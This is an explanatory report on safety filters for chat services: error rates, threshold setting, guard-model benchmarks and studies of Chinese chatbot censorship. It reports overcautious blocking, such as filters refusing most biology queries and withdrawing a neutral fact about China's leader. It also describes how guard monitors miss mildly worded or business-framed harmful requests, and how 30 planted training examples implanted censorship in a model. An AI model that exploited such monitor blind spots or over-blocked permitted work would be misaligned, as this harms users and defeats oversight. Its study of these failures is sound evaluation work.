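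In such cases the service can abstain. Obeso and colleagues tested this on hard factual questions by stopping the answer and replacing it with "I don't know" whenever the probe's score crossed a threshold. Without the probe, Llama 3.3 70B attempted about 80% of the questions and got fewer than 30% of its attempts right. The probe made the remaining answers more accurate, but reducing hallucinations meaningfully also meant losing about half of the correct answers. Obeso and colleagues consider this loss too large for ordinary use. It may be acceptable for a question about a drug dose, where a wrong answer can injure someone and a pharmacist can supply the right one.

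A warning label leaves the answer in place, so it works only if users act on it. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews the experiments on this question and finds the weakest and most mixed effects for general warnings. In one study, medical students used ChatGPT to help with diagnoses, and the standard notice that it can make mistakes did not change how much they followed its advice. In another, a warning made people more sceptical of AI in general but did not reduce the influence of the false statements they read.

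More specific help worked better. In three kinds of task, people made fewer mistakes when they received a description of where the system tends to fail. Links to sources and visible inconsistencies also reduced reliance on wrong answers in some experiments. Explanations, however, made people rely more on both correct and incorrect answers.

Reference links can also mislead readers. In a randomised experiment for *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) asked 4,927 people representative of American adults to rate AI search results on subjects such as vaccines and gun control. Adding links raised participants' trust about as much when the links were broken or invented as when they were valid. Links seem to reassure people who don't open them, as well as helping those who do. A service should therefore test each link before showing it and check that the page supports the sentence beside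 it.

Li and Aral also coloured parts of the text to show how confident the model was, which lowered trust whether the confidence shown was high or low. Marking doubtful sentences may therefore make readers warier of the whole answer without helping them tell which parts are true. The experiment measured self-reported trust, and readers with something at stake might read more closely.

The evidence favours a short warning attached to the doubtful claim, with a way to check it. For example, the warning "We could not confirm this campus. See the college's admissions page" gives the student a next step, unlike a permanent notice at the bottom of the screen. But if the checker flags 5% of correct claims, most long answers will carry a warning, and students may learn to ignore it.

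## Measuring error rates and setting the threshold

A filter errs when it passes an answer that breaks the rules or flags one that doesn't. Lowering the threshold at which it acts catches more violations but also flags more acceptable answers. The right threshold depends on how much harm each kind of error does and on how rare violations are, and published test scores seldom reflect either.

### Four possible outcomes

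Suppose a service gives 10 million answers a day and 0.1% of them, or 10,000, violate its policy. The filter catches 90% of the violations and wrongly flags 1% of the acceptable answers.

| | Violating answers | Acceptable answers |
|---|---|---|
| Filter flags | 9,000 | 99,900 |
| Filter passes | 1,000 | 9,890,100 |

The filter catches 9,000 of the 10,000 violations, so its recall is 90%. It also flags 99,900 of the 9,990,000 acceptable answers, a false positive rate of 1%. Of the 108,900 answers it flags in all, 9,000 are violations, so its precision is about 8%.

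Precision is low because acceptable answers outnumber violations by 999 to one. If $\pi$ is the share of answers that violate the policy, $R$ the recall and $F$ the false positive rate, then

$$P = \frac{\pi R}{\pi R + (1-\pi) F}$$

If violations became ten times rarer and the filter stayed the same, its precision would fall to about 0.9%.

F1, which combines precision and recall, also depends on $\pi$. In this example, F1 is 0.15. On a test set in which half the texts are violations, the same filter would have a precision of 99% and an F1 of 0.94. Many published scores come from test sets with a large share of violations, so they are a poor guide to how many false alarms a filter will raise in use.

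Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are correct, is even less informative. This filter is right 98.99% of the time, but a filter that never flagged anything would be right 99.9% of the time.

### The reviewers' workload

Reviewing 108,900 flagged answers a day at 30 seconds each would take about 908 hours, or 113 people working eight hours without a break. They would spend 833 of those hours on acceptable answers. If the filter blocked flagged answers automatically instead, the service would withhold 99,900 acceptable answers a day.

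If a better detector had the same recall but a false positive rate of 0.05%, it would wrongly flag 4,995 answers. Its precision would be about 64%, and review would take 117 hours, or about 15 people's work. Perfect recall would improve precision much less. A filter that caught all 10,000 violations but still flagged 1% of acceptable answers would have a precision of 9%.

### Moving the threshold

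A provider can't make the first detector perform like the second just by raising the threshold, because that also lowers recall. The table illustrates this for one detector, using invented but plausible rates.

| Threshold | Recall | False positive rate | Violations missed | Acceptable answers flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 97% | 5% | 300 | 499,500 | 2% |
| 0.50 | 90% | 1% | 1,000 | 99,900 | 8% |
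| 0.80 | 75% | 0.2% | 2,500 | 19,980 | 27% |
| 0.95 | 55% | 0.05% | 4,500 | 4,995 | 52% |

Researchers often summarise such a table in a single AUROC score, which covers every threshold. But a service uses only one threshold, usually set for a very low false positive rate, and a detector with a good AUROC can still do badly there. In *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, a probe that read the model's internal state had an AUROC of 0.92 on mildly worded harmful requests. At a false positive rate of 1%, it flagged 45% of them.

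Providers also need to know what a score means. A score of 0.99 looks like a 99% chance of a violation, but most detectors are overconfident. Hu (2026), in *Safety-Flag*, tested six general-purpose models and four guard models on about 1,400 items from seven English test sets. All six general-purpose models were overconfident. A simple correction called temperature scaling reduced the gap between their scores and their actual accuracy by a factor of 2.8 to 6. It converts a score $s$ into

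$$s' = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z/T}}, \qquad z = \ln\frac{s}{1-s}$$

where the provider fits $T$ on labelled examples. The best value ranged from 2.7 for OLMo 2 to 9.0 for Llama 3.1. With those values, a score of 0.99 becomes 0.85 for OLMo and 0.62 for Llama. The correction doesn't change which items score higher than others, so it makes a threshold easier to interpret without making the detector any better.

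Half of Hu's items were harmful, so even the corrected scores would be far too high for live traffic. When violations and acceptable texts are equally common, a corrected score of 0.85 means odds of about 5.5 to one that a text is a violation. If only one answer in 1,000 is a violation, the odds fall to about one in 180. A provider should therefore fit the correction on a sample of its own traffic, or adjust the scores for the difference in the share of violations.

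### Why a second layer helps less than multiplication suggests

Suppose a model gives forbidden answers to 10% of risky prompts, and a filter catches 90% of forbidden answers. Multiplying the model's 10% failure rate by the filter's 10% miss rate implies that users receive forbidden answers to 1% of risky prompts. But this works only if the filter's recall is also 90% on this model's failures, and providers usually measure recall on a general test set. If the model and the filter tend to fail on the same cases, the filter might catch only 60% of the model's forbidden answers, and users would then receive forbidden answers to 4% of risky prompts.

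*Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* measures the overlap between a monitor's errors and the model's. Google's Gemma 4 answered 340 of 647 mildly worded harmful requests. The monitor, Qwen3Guard, flagged 40% of the 647, so it would have missed about 204 of the 340 if its errors were unrelated to Gemma's. It missed about 250, because it flagged only 26% of the requests that Gemma answered, compared with 55% of those that Gemma refused.

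Adding more monitors hardly helped. At a combined false positive rate of 1%, all seven together missed 184 of the 344 requests that Gemma answered only when they were worded more mildly. The best monitor alone missed 153. Each extra monitor adds false alarms, so keeping the combined rate at 1% requires stricter thresholds. In 15 of the 21 possible pairs, the two monitors missed the same requests more often than chance would predict.

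The likely cause is that both the model and the guards treat blunt wording as a sign of harm. When the experimenters shifted Qwen3Guard's internal state in the direction associated with blunter wording, it flagged 100% of the mild requests that Gemma had answered, even though the text had not changed. Training the guard on mild, direct and blunt versions of both harmful and harmless requests raised its recall on answered requests from 24% to 89%.

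These monitors judged requests. The overlap may be smaller for an output filter, since an answer can state explicitly what the request only implied.

The evidence conflicts on whether a model's internal state can supply a more independent check. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) compared monitors that read this state with the model's own refusals, setting thresholds so that both stopped the same number of harmless prompts, and found no advantage. But Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes an internal probe and a separate classifier that each caught things the other missed. Anthropic built its system for a narrow set of weapons-related topics, which may explain some of the difference. A provider can settle the question for its own service by collecting forbidden answers its model has given and running the filter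 on those alone.

### How guard models compare in outside tests

Two detectors with similar accuracy can make opposite mistakes. In Hu's comparison, Gemma 2 was right on 83% of items and GPT-4.1 mini on 85%. But Gemma flagged 27% of the harmless items and missed 8% of the harmful ones, while GPT-4.1 mini flagged 6% and missed 25%. At the extremes, Llama 3.1 flagged 85% of harmless items and OLMo 2 missed 54% of harmful ones.

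All four guard models had lower false-alarm rates than the general-purpose models' average of 33%. However, Llama Guard 3 missed 34.5% of harmful items and Google's ShieldGemma missed 50.2%. ShieldGemma's policy covers only four types of harm, so it missed most of the violations in one test set covering a much wider range of harms. Before comparing scores, a provider should check that a guard model covers the provider's policy.

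*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) found an even wider range of accuracy among ten guard models, from 38.0% to 85.3% on 1,445 prompts. Qwen3Guard scored highest. Because 935 of the prompts were harmful, a guard that flagged everything would have scored 65%, and one that flagged nothing would have scored 35%, close to the lowest score.

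Young also compared the guards' accuracy on prompts from public collections with their accuracy on 145 new prompts. Qwen3Guard's accuracy fell from 91.0% on the public prompts to 33.8% on the new ones. The smallest drop was 6.5 percentage points, for a version of IBM's Granite Guardian. Young suspects that some guards were trained on the public prompts or similar ones.

That is plausible, but the new prompts may also have been harder, since many of them presented harmful requests as business or research tasks. With only 145 prompts, the margin of error is about eight points. The drop therefore shows that guards can fail badly on unfamiliar material, but not how much of the failure comes from memorised examples.

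*GuardNet* (2026) reports a more extreme case. One detector had a perfect F1 on a test that overlapped with public data, but an F1 of zero on 200 examples published after its release, which means it caught none of the harmful ones. The 200 examples came from JailbreakBench, which Young counted among the public sources. A test set that is new to one detector may already be in the next one's training data, so providers need to keep some test examples private.

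Llama Guard 3 caught about 65% of harmful items in Hu's comparison and at most 22% in Young's, which used different prompts. A single recall figure therefore means little unless the provider's traffic resembles the test.

### Languages and dialects

Most guard models do best in English. *UbuntuGuard* (2026) tested several families of models on policies and conversations written for African settings, and each family scored highest in English. Some English scores exceeded 97, which could lead a provider to overestimate how well the same models would work in local languages.

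Training guard models in more languages helps. *CultureGuard* (2025) describes a guard model trained on 386,661 examples in nine languages. Its developers found that it performed 31% better on multilingual tests than its English predecessor, but only 1.3% better than another multilingual guard. Most of the improvement could therefore come from adding languages rather than from this particular method.

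Even within one country, people may write in ways that were rare in a guard's training data. In *Lost in Localization*, Chua, Tan and colleagues (2025) found large drops in performance when they tested 13 moderation systems on Singlish, a form of English that borrows from Malay, Hokkien and Tamil, and on the Chinese, Malay and Tamil used in Singapore.

The test began with comments from local forums, some of which were turned into requests. Language models then generated Singlish examples that five existing moderation systems misjudged. Three language models labelled the 1,341 texts by majority vote, and another translated them using examples that professional linguists had approved. About a fifth of the texts came from the search for examples the systems misjudged, so the test probably exaggerates how often those systems fail in ordinary use. But only translating standard English texts would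 have missed local slang.

A provider in China has the same reason to test for dialects, internet slang and traditional characters. The Chinese part of the Singapore test can't replace this because its categories leave out most of the political content that Chinese law prohibits.

### When the labels are wrong

Some of a guard's apparent errors are labeling mistakes in the test data. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) re-examined 1,420 cases in which its guard disagreed with the labels. Of the apparent misses, 77% were harmless texts wrongly labeled harmful, such as obvious exaggeration or requests for public information. Only 3% of the apparent false alarms had wrong labels.

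Label errors on this scale could greatly change a guard's measured miss rate. If a guard seems to miss 100 of 1,000 texts labeled harmful, but 77 of those 100 are really harmless, it has missed 23 of 923, and its miss rate is 2.5% instead of 10%.

*CourtGuard* (2026) found errors in the other direction. It audited cases where the system flagged content that the test set had labeled safe, and changed a label only if all three human reviewers agreed with the system. This reversed about 14% of the audited labels in each of two widely used test sets, BeaverTails and ToxicChat.

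In both audits, developers concentrated on cases where their own system had been marked wrong. Correcting only those labels tends to raise the system's score, because nobody looks for cases where the system and the label made the same mistake. A fairer audit would also recheck a random sample of cases where the system and the label agreed. Hu's check was less exposed to this problem because two commercial models relabelled 150 items without seeing the original labels. They agreed closely with those labels, with kappas of 0.89 and 0.87.

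Automated judges can also agree on most answers while disagreeing about the violations. In *Dual-Adversarial Safety Alignment* (2026), two of them rated the same 400 answers:

| | DeepSeek-based judge: unsafe | DeepSeek-based judge: safe |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard: unsafe | 36 | 26 |
| Llama Guard: safe | 13 | 325 |

Llama Guard and the other judge agreed on 90% of the answers, but mostly on the safe ones. Of the 62 answers that Llama Guard labeled unsafe, the other judge labeled 26 safe. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is only 0.59.

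Small differences between guards mean little when the labels are this uncertain. In *Safety Reconstructed* (2026), the four best guards had F1 scores between 82.8 and 84.9. A provider could reasonably choose among them based on speed, cost or the types of mistake they make.

### Harmless questions that look harmful

Two of those four guards differ more clearly on questions that only sound dangerous. XSTest, a common test of over-blocking, includes harmless prompts with alarming words. *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) gives the example of someone who wants to "kill" a computer process. Another test, PHTest, includes questions such as how to kill a mosquito.

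*Safety Reconstructed* found that WildGuard, which had the second-highest overall F1, wrongly flagged about 23% of PHTest's harmless prompts, compared with about 5% for Llama Guard 3 and 7% for Llama Guard 4. The Chinese standard lets a model refuse at most 5% of the questions it should answer, although that limit applies to the model rather than to a filter and is measured on different questions.

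Llama Guard does well on PHTest because it flags fewer texts in general, which is also why it misses so many harmful ones in other tests. A filter that flagged nothing would get a perfect score on PHTest. XSTest includes harmful prompts that resemble the harmless ones, so it can show whether a guard distinguishes between them or just flags very little.

Over-blocking tests help find the words and topics that cause false alarms, but their error rates don't carry over to live traffic. The tests use harmless questions that mention things like killing, which few users ask about, so a guard that wrongly flags a quarter of the test questions might wrongly flag only a small fraction of 1% of ordinary ones.

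### Error rates in live traffic

Anthropic uses classifiers on its own services to screen for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Its paper *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that they raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points in a random sample of 5,000 conversations and increased computing costs by 23.7%. The rise in refusals, about 19 conversations, was not statistically significant, so the true effect may have been zero.

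*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports that these refusals and the extra computing had made the first system harder to deploy. In the next version, a lightweight internal probe passes what it flags to a stronger check, so a false alarm from the probe doesn't immediately lead to a refusal. Anthropic found that this system refused 0.05% of harmless queries in one month of traffic on Claude Sonnet 4.5, and estimated that it added about 1% to computing on a different model, Claude Opus 4.0.

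At a false positive rate of 0.05%, the filter in the example service would wrongly refuse about 5,000 answers a day. That rate is far lower than the rates in over-blocking tests, partly because most traffic is unrelated to the forbidden subjects. A filter for all 31 Chinese risks would have many more chances to make mistakes.

Refusal rates don't measure recall. Operators see the answers their filter blocks, but they don't know how many violations got through unless they look for them. People who try to evade a filter adapt to its weaknesses, so recall on ordinary traffic will overstate how well the filter stops them.

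In June 2026, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 with much broader classifiers, covering cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model's abilities. They triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions. That rate can't be compared with the earlier 0.05%, because one session can contain many requests and the 5% includes correct detections. When a classifier triggered, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead. A false alarm therefore usually gave the user a weaker answer instead of none, which made a lower threshold easier to justify.

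Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) uses the term "safety margin" for the probably harmless requests that the classifiers block. Anthropic made the margin larger for Fable than for any earlier model, so that the classifiers would miss fewer harmful requests. A new cybersecurity classifier, added at the end of June, flagged more harmless requests during routine coding.

Anthropic initially blocked almost every biology query because it judged that a single serious misuse could be catastrophic. It then rewrote the policy with detailed exceptions, consulted experts, retrained the classifier and tested it again. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that this reduced switches to the weaker model on biology queries by about 85%. The gain came largely from defining more precisely what to allow and training the classifier to make that distinction, which moving a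 threshold couldn't have done. The classifier still blocks professional work in fields such as virology and toxicology.

In September, Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reported about 60% fewer interventions by the cybersecurity filter per session of Claude Code, the company's programming tool. Part of the drop came from a policy change that lets users look for software vulnerabilities with the model. Flagging requests to do so used to count as a correct detection, so the 60% doesn't measure how much more accurate the filter became.

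The Batch's *Claude's Benchmark Problems* describes a related problem for outside testers. Testing the model without its classifiers measures a version the public can't use, while results with the classifiers on may be out of date as soon as Anthropic adjusts them. Anthropic is still trying to reduce false alarms on the current version, Fable 5.2, where classifiers check every request.

### Pricing the two errors

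Before choosing a threshold, a provider has to decide how many false alarms it would accept to prevent one miss. If a miss is $\lambda$ times as costly as a false alarm, the filter should act when the probability of a violation exceeds

$$\frac{1}{1+\lambda}$$

For a mild insult, $\lambda$ might be 20, so the filter should act when the probability is above 4.8%. For weapon instructions, $\lambda$ might be 1,000, which lowers the threshold to 0.1%. That is the average probability across all answers in the example service, so the filter would flag every answer more suspicious than average. Few providers could run such a filter, which is a good reason to look for a better detector or a milder response than blocking.

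Hu compares whole detectors in a similar way:

$$C = (1-\pi)F + \pi\lambda M$$

where $M$ is the share of violations missed and $C$ is the expected cost per item, counted in false alarms. By this measure, OLMo 2 is the cheapest of the models compared when no more than 5% of content is harmful, because it raises few false alarms.

The comparison leaves out the option of having no filter, which has an expected loss of $\pi\lambda$. At a violation rate of 0.1% and with Hu's error rates, that loss would be lower than with either OLMo 2 or Qwen2.5-32B, the most accurate model in the comparison, until a miss was about 200 times as bad as a false alarm. Above that ratio, Qwen would be the better choice. A filter for minor violations can therefore do more harm than good, although both models would raise fewer false alarms on ordinary traffic than on Hu's test items.

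A Chinese provider has less freedom to set $\lambda$. If a court or regulator treats every illegal answer as a breach, the provider has to weight misses very heavily for illegal content, though it can be more lenient about doubtful facts.

### Sampling what the filter let through

Reviewers can estimate precision by labeling a random sample of flagged answers. With the original filter, 1,000 flagged answers would contain about 83 violations, which is enough for a rough estimate. Estimating recall is much harder because the missed violations are scattered among 9.9 million unflagged answers. Finding 100 missed violations by random sampling would take about 8,250 hours at 30 seconds an answer.

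Reviewers can read fewer answers if they sample more heavily where misses are likely. Suppose the 100,000 answers just below the threshold contain 600 missed violations. Reviewers read a random 5,000 of them and find about 30. Each sampled answer represents 20, so they estimate about 600 missed violations. They also read 5,000 of the remaining 9.8 million answers and find none.

Finding no violations in a sample doesn't prove that none exist. As a rule of thumb, if a random sample of $n$ items contains no violations, the true share is below $3/n$ with 95% confidence. Here the limit is 0.06%, or about 5,900 answers. If the filter caught 9,000 violations, its recall could be anywhere from about 58% to 94%, and a provider that reports 94% is counting only the misses it knows how to find.

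A second detector can search a much larger sample, with people reviewing what it flags. Majumdar and colleagues paid 1.2 cents per item for their most expensive model. At that rate, checking a million unflagged answers would cost about $12,000. The second detector should differ from the first as much as possible, or it will miss the same violations.

Measuring a very low false positive rate also takes a large sample. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* set its 1% thresholds on 10,000 harmless prompts, so 100 of them were above each threshold. At a rate of 0.05%, only five would be above the threshold, and the true rate could be anywhere from 0.02% to 0.12%. With 200,000 harmless prompts, about 100 would be above it, and the estimate would usually be within about 20% of the true rate.

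### A threshold for each category

Separate thresholds for each category let the provider apply a different $\lambda$ to each and allow for some violations being much rarer than others. A single threshold would treat an insult and a bomb recipe alike. The provider should also check each major language and dialect separately, since the same score may mean different things in English and Singlish.

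False alarms add up across categories. If a filter has 31 categories, each with a false positive rate of 0.1%, and their errors are independent, it will wrongly flag about 3% of acceptable answers. To keep the total at 1%, the rate per category must average about 0.03%. The provider can allow a higher rate in categories where a miss is most serious and a lower rate in the others.

Each category can also have two thresholds. The filter blocks answers above the higher one and sends those between the two to a slower check or a human reviewer. This works only if the detector is less confident when it is wrong. Hu simulated sending the lowest-confidence half of the items to reviewers. The error rate on the remaining half fell from 17.3% to 8.4% for Gemma 2, but OLMo 2 was still wrong on 24.7% because it made many of its mistakes with high confidence.

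### Retesting after every change

A new chat model writes different answers, so a threshold that suited the old one may no longer work, even if the filter hasn't changed. A policy change alters which answers count as violations, so the provider has to relabel its test examples before it can compare results.

Small changes to a guard's instructions can also change the errors it makes. When Hu swapped the letters that stood for "flag" and "do not flag", the main type of error reversed in four of 12 combinations of model and test set. Rewording the policy reversed it in only one of 12. A provider should therefore rerun its tests after editing a prompt, as it would after retraining a model.

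Comparing two versions of a filter takes the least labeling when reviewers run both on the same answers and label only those on which the versions disagree. If the new version flags 3,000 answers that the old one passed, and passes 8,000 that the old one flagged, reviewers can label a sample from each group to see where the new version is better and where it is worse. They should still label some answers on which the versions agree, because both may make the same mistakes. Providers can make this comparison before the new version affects users by running it on live traffic without letting it block anything.

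## How Chinese services filter in practice

Outsiders can't see the thresholds that Chinese chat services use, but they can ask a service the same question several times and record what it blocks. *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services*, by Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues, reports the results of doing this with five services in March 2025. The paper was presented in February 2026 at NDSS, a computer security conference. The services blocked questions very consistently but answers erratically, and one of the answers they withdrew merely named China's leader.

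### Five services and 240 queries

The team tested Baidu-Chat, DeepSeek, ByteDance's Doubao, Moonshot AI's Kimi and Alibaba's Qwen. They worked with three experts on Chinese information controls to write 80 questions that might be sensitive. Each question had three versions, in English, in the simplified Chinese characters used in mainland China and in the traditional characters used in Taiwan, for a total of 240 queries.

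From 9 to 16 March, a program typed every query into every service five times, each time in a new conversation with web search available. For each of these 6,000 chats, the team compared the page with the service's own status messages, because a block message can look like an ordinary reply from the model, as Doubao's "Sorry, I can't answer your question" does.

The table gives the number of queries that each service blocked in at least one of the five runs.

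| Service | English (of 80) | Simplified Chinese (of 80) | Traditional Chinese (of 80) | Total (of 240) | Most common block |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baidu-Chat | 59 | 61 | 66 | 186 | Answer (79% of blocks) |
| Kimi | 37 | 39 | 41 | 117 | Answer (53%) |
| DeepSeek | 28 | 30 | 30 | 88 | Answer (62%) |
| Qwen | 16 | 24 | 22 | 62 | Question (74%) |
| Doubao | 3 | 5 | 6 | 14 | Question (89%) |

The totals make blocking look more frequent than it was, because a query counts as blocked if any one of its five runs was blocked. Baidu-Chat blocked 78% of the queries at least once but only 42% of its 1,200 chats. Kimi blocked 49% of queries and 32% of chats, and DeepSeek blocked 37% of queries and 19% of chats.

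All five companies are subject to the same law, yet Baidu-Chat blocked 13 times as many queries as Doubao. Providers write their own keyword lists and set their own thresholds, which could explain much of the difference. Their models also differ, and a filter has less to block when the model has learned to avoid a subject. Doubao may therefore not have fully answered the 226 queries it didn't block.

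The team connected from the United States. A smaller test run from Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan in February 2025 found the same pattern. Neither test covered users in mainland China, who might have encountered stricter filters.

### Blocks on the question, the search and the answer

An input block stops the chat before the service searches or the model writes. When DeepSeek, Doubao, Kimi or Qwen blocked a query at this stage, it did so in all five runs. All four blocked the Chinese versions of "What happened in Tiananmen Square in 1989?" and "What does 'May 35th' mean?". "May 35th" is code for 4 June, the date of the crackdown on the Tiananmen protests.

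Either a fixed keyword list or a classifier with a fixed threshold would produce this consistency. DeepSeek, Doubao and Qwen input-blocked exactly the same questions in simplified and traditional characters but a largely different set in English. Qwen blocked two of the three questions about disputed sovereignty in English but usually answered both in full in Chinese. A filter that judged meaning would treat translations of the same question alike, so these services probably relied on separate word lists or training examples for each language.

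Some services blocked chats during or after the web search. Baidu-Chat blocked only one chat at the input stage, but it stopped 38 just before it would have received search results. Because Baidu-Chat searches using the user's own words, blocking at this point works much like checking the question. After the search results arrived, Kimi stopped 121 chats, nearly a third of all its blocks, and Baidu-Chat stopped 69. DeepSeek also blocked chats at this stage.

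DeepSeek searched in 15% of the chats that passed its input check. It answered 22% of the chats in which it searched without a block, compared with 88% of those in which it didn't. Foreign news reports may have led the model to include names and events it would otherwise have left out. But DeepSeek decided when to search, and it may have searched mainly for the most contentious questions. When the results included a page from Wikipedia, also a foreign source, DeepSeek blocked 28 of 33 chats, but Qwen blocked only 34 of 373.

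An output block stops or removes an answer that the model has already begun to write. Slides from Ablove and colleagues' talk show Qwen responding to "Tell me about mass surveillance in China". Qwen found pages from Wikipedia and Human Rights Watch and wrote about city cameras and the surveillance of Muslims in Xinjiang, and then a content warning replaced the text. The answers that DeepSeek and Qwen withdrew were on average nearly as long as their complete ones, while Kimi stopped earlier. These services evidently chose to start showing answers quickly rather than check them in full first, and users could sometimes glimpse an answer before it vanished.

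When Baidu-Chat blocked an output, it generated the full answer but displayed only the beginning, sometimes just a word or two. In milder cases, Baidu-Chat and Qwen left the answer on the screen and added a warning or suggested another topic.

### The same question with different outcomes

Output blocks were far less consistent than input blocks. Of the 349 pairs of query and service that produced an output block at least once, only 29 (8%) did so in all five runs.

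The text of a question is identical in every run, but the answer isn't, because the model draws its words partly at random. Suppose a share $q$ of a model's answers to some question contain text that triggers the filter. If the runs are independent, the probabilities of five blocks and of at least one are

$$P(\text{all five}) = q^5, \qquad P(\text{at least one}) = 1-(1-q)^5$$

If $q$ is one half, the service blocks all five answers 3% of the time and at least one 97% of the time. This can happen even if the filter applies the same rule every time. Search results that change between runs add more variation.

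Some questions lead to the same sensitive content almost every time. Baidu-Chat withdrew its answer to "Sources of tension between the U.S. and China?" in at least four of five runs in each language, because the answer tends to mention territorial disputes in the South China Sea. Other questions trigger a block only occasionally, so a single attempt will usually miss it. If a filter blocks one answer in five, five attempts have a 67% chance of revealing it.

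### A correct answer withdrawn because of a name

When Ablove and colleagues asked "Who is the leader of China?", Qwen wrote that Xi Jinping leads the country, is its president and draws influence from his position in the Communist Party. The service then replaced the answer with a warning that the output "may contain inappropriate content". DeepSeek withdrew its answer in at least four of five runs in each language, and the researchers attribute these withdrawals to Xi's name. Kimi blocked the question itself when it was written in simplified characters, but not in traditional ones.

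The answer is true and neutral, and it contains none of the content prohibited by Article 4 of the Interim Measures. A filter that flags any text containing the leader's name can't distinguish this answer from an insult or a rumour of a coup.

The block looks like a false positive under the law, but it may be correct under the provider's own policy, since a company could decide that its chatbot should never discuss the leader. Providers have an incentive to adopt such a policy, because a regulator might suspend a service that insults Xi, while a user who can't get a basic fact will probably look elsewhere. A provider that therefore worries much more about failing to block prohibited content than about blocking harmless content will set a very low threshold, and many neutral sentences about Xi could exceed it.

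The national standard does little to discourage providers from withdrawing answers, because its limit on refusals applies to the model's raw output. A model can pass by naming Xi even if the provider's filter then withdraws the answer.

The leader question shows that these filters have made mistakes, at least by the law's definition, but their false positive rate can't be calculated from the study. That would require a sample of ordinary answers labelled by people. The team chose questions likely to trigger a block and did not label the answers as lawful or unlawful.

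If one request in 1,000 resembles the questions in the study and Baidu-Chat blocks 42% of those, it blocks 420 such requests per million. The study has no data on the other 999,000. The service might block none of them, or it might block 10,000 recipes and emails, and the study's results would be the same. Precision is also unknown, because nobody has determined how many of the blocked requests contained a violation.

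### What the filters inherit from chat censorship

Chinese internet companies filtered messages between people for years before they had to filter a model's answers. Ablove and colleagues trace the practice through earlier research. A 2011 study found keyword filtering and surveillance in TOM-Skype, the main version of Skype in China. The program did most of the filtering on the user's own computer. Research on WeChat in 2016 showed that combinations of keywords, as well as single words, could trigger censorship. By 2018, researchers had found WeChat filtering images with more complex methods on its servers. A 2021 study followed changes in WeChat's keyword censorship around the Communist Party's 19th National Congress.

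Like a chat message, a prompt is written by the user, usually short, and complete before the check begins, so a company can apply an existing filter almost unchanged. Baidu's block before the search also resembles the way search engines filter queries.

The method suits chatbot answers less well than messages between users. A WeChat user chooses to write a sensitive name, but a chatbot may produce one in reply to an innocent question, and the user can't know in advance which words to avoid. A list meant to catch political gossip can therefore cause a chatbot to withdraw a fact found in Chinese schoolbooks.

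The national standard also returns to the oldest arrangement, filtering on the user's own device. Its output check for models on phones runs there, as most of TOM-Skype's filtering did.

### Refusals and omissions that come from training

The block counts leave out trained refusals, which the model writes itself. DeepSeek gave the same refusal, word for word, 36 times, including to a question about the Great Leap Forward, the 1958 to 1962 campaign that led to mass famine. Doubao refused 11 times, Kimi eight and Qwen twice. On average, a question that drew a trained refusal did so in only three of five runs.

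Training can also teach a model to leave something out of a normal-looking answer. When the team asked Qwen in simplified Chinese why Qin Gang, a former foreign minister, had been dismissed, one of the five answers denied the dismissal and called his departure a normal rotation of officials. The other four reported his dismissal and the alleged affair behind it. No filter acted on any of the five answers.

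Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025), in *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, tried to measure such omissions in DeepSeek-R1. In February and March 2025, they used DeepSeek's official API to ask the model, in Chinese, to comment on 646 topics. The topics came from *China Digital Times*, which archives articles that Chinese censors have removed. The researchers checked whether words from the topic appeared in R1's written reasoning but not in its answer.

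DeepSeek gave no answer on 12 topics, returning the error "Content Exists Risk" on four and an empty reply on eight. On 72 others, its reasoning contained words from the topic but its answer contained none of them. None of this happened with 20 neutral topics.

The error message almost certainly came from a separate check. The 72 evasive answers are harder to explain, because either training or software between the reasoning and the answer could have caused them. Counting words is also a rough measure, because it counts a paraphrase as an omission and does not flag a patriotic stock answer about Taiwan that repeats the word "Taiwan".

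Qiu and colleagues then gave R1's reasoning to another DeepSeek model, V3, and compared the two models' answers. R1's answers more often lacked words such as "transparency" and "oversight", but they also more often lacked words such as "dimension" and "core", so part of the difference may be stylistic.

Running R1 outside DeepSeek's service gives clearer evidence that the model learned in training to censor. In *R1dacted*, Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) collected 10,030 English prompts that R1 censored but three American models did not treat as unsafe. In 97.3% of cases, R1 skipped its reasoning and gave a stock answer favourable to China, and in the rest it refused. For instance, when asked about the background to Taiwan's independence movement, it said that Taiwan had always been part of China. The behaviour persisted when people ran the model privately, where DeepSeek's filters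 could not have caused it.

The team kept only prompts that R1 censored, so these figures don't measure how often it censors political questions in general. The team also wrote 30 new questions on each of 96 sensitive topics, and R1 censored all 30 questions on 66 of the topics.

### When someone else runs the model

DeepSeek and Alibaba publish the weights (the learned numbers that make a model work) of many of their models, so anyone with enough computing power can download and run them. The download includes the refusals and omissions a model learned in training, because they are part of the weights, but not the provider's filter, which is separate software on the provider's servers. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) makes this distinction for DeepSeek's R1 and describes its censorship as neither "a thin detachable mask on a neutral core" nor a permanent feature.

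The amount of censorship trained into a model varies greatly between models from the same company. When Naseh and colleagues put their 10,030 prompts to DeepSeek-V3 on Microsoft's Azure cloud, it gave stock answers to 12.92% and refused 0.48%. Six smaller models that DeepSeek had trained on R1's output censored at most 0.3%. Training another model on R1's answers may therefore not reproduce the censorship, although copying the weights does.

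Developers can also add such behaviour with few training examples. Naseh and colleagues inserted 30 censored answers about Taiwan into a set of 1,000 training examples for a small Qwen model. The model then gave censored answers to 191 of 200 new questions about Taiwan, with little effect on its mathematical ability. The censorship spread to other sensitive topics.

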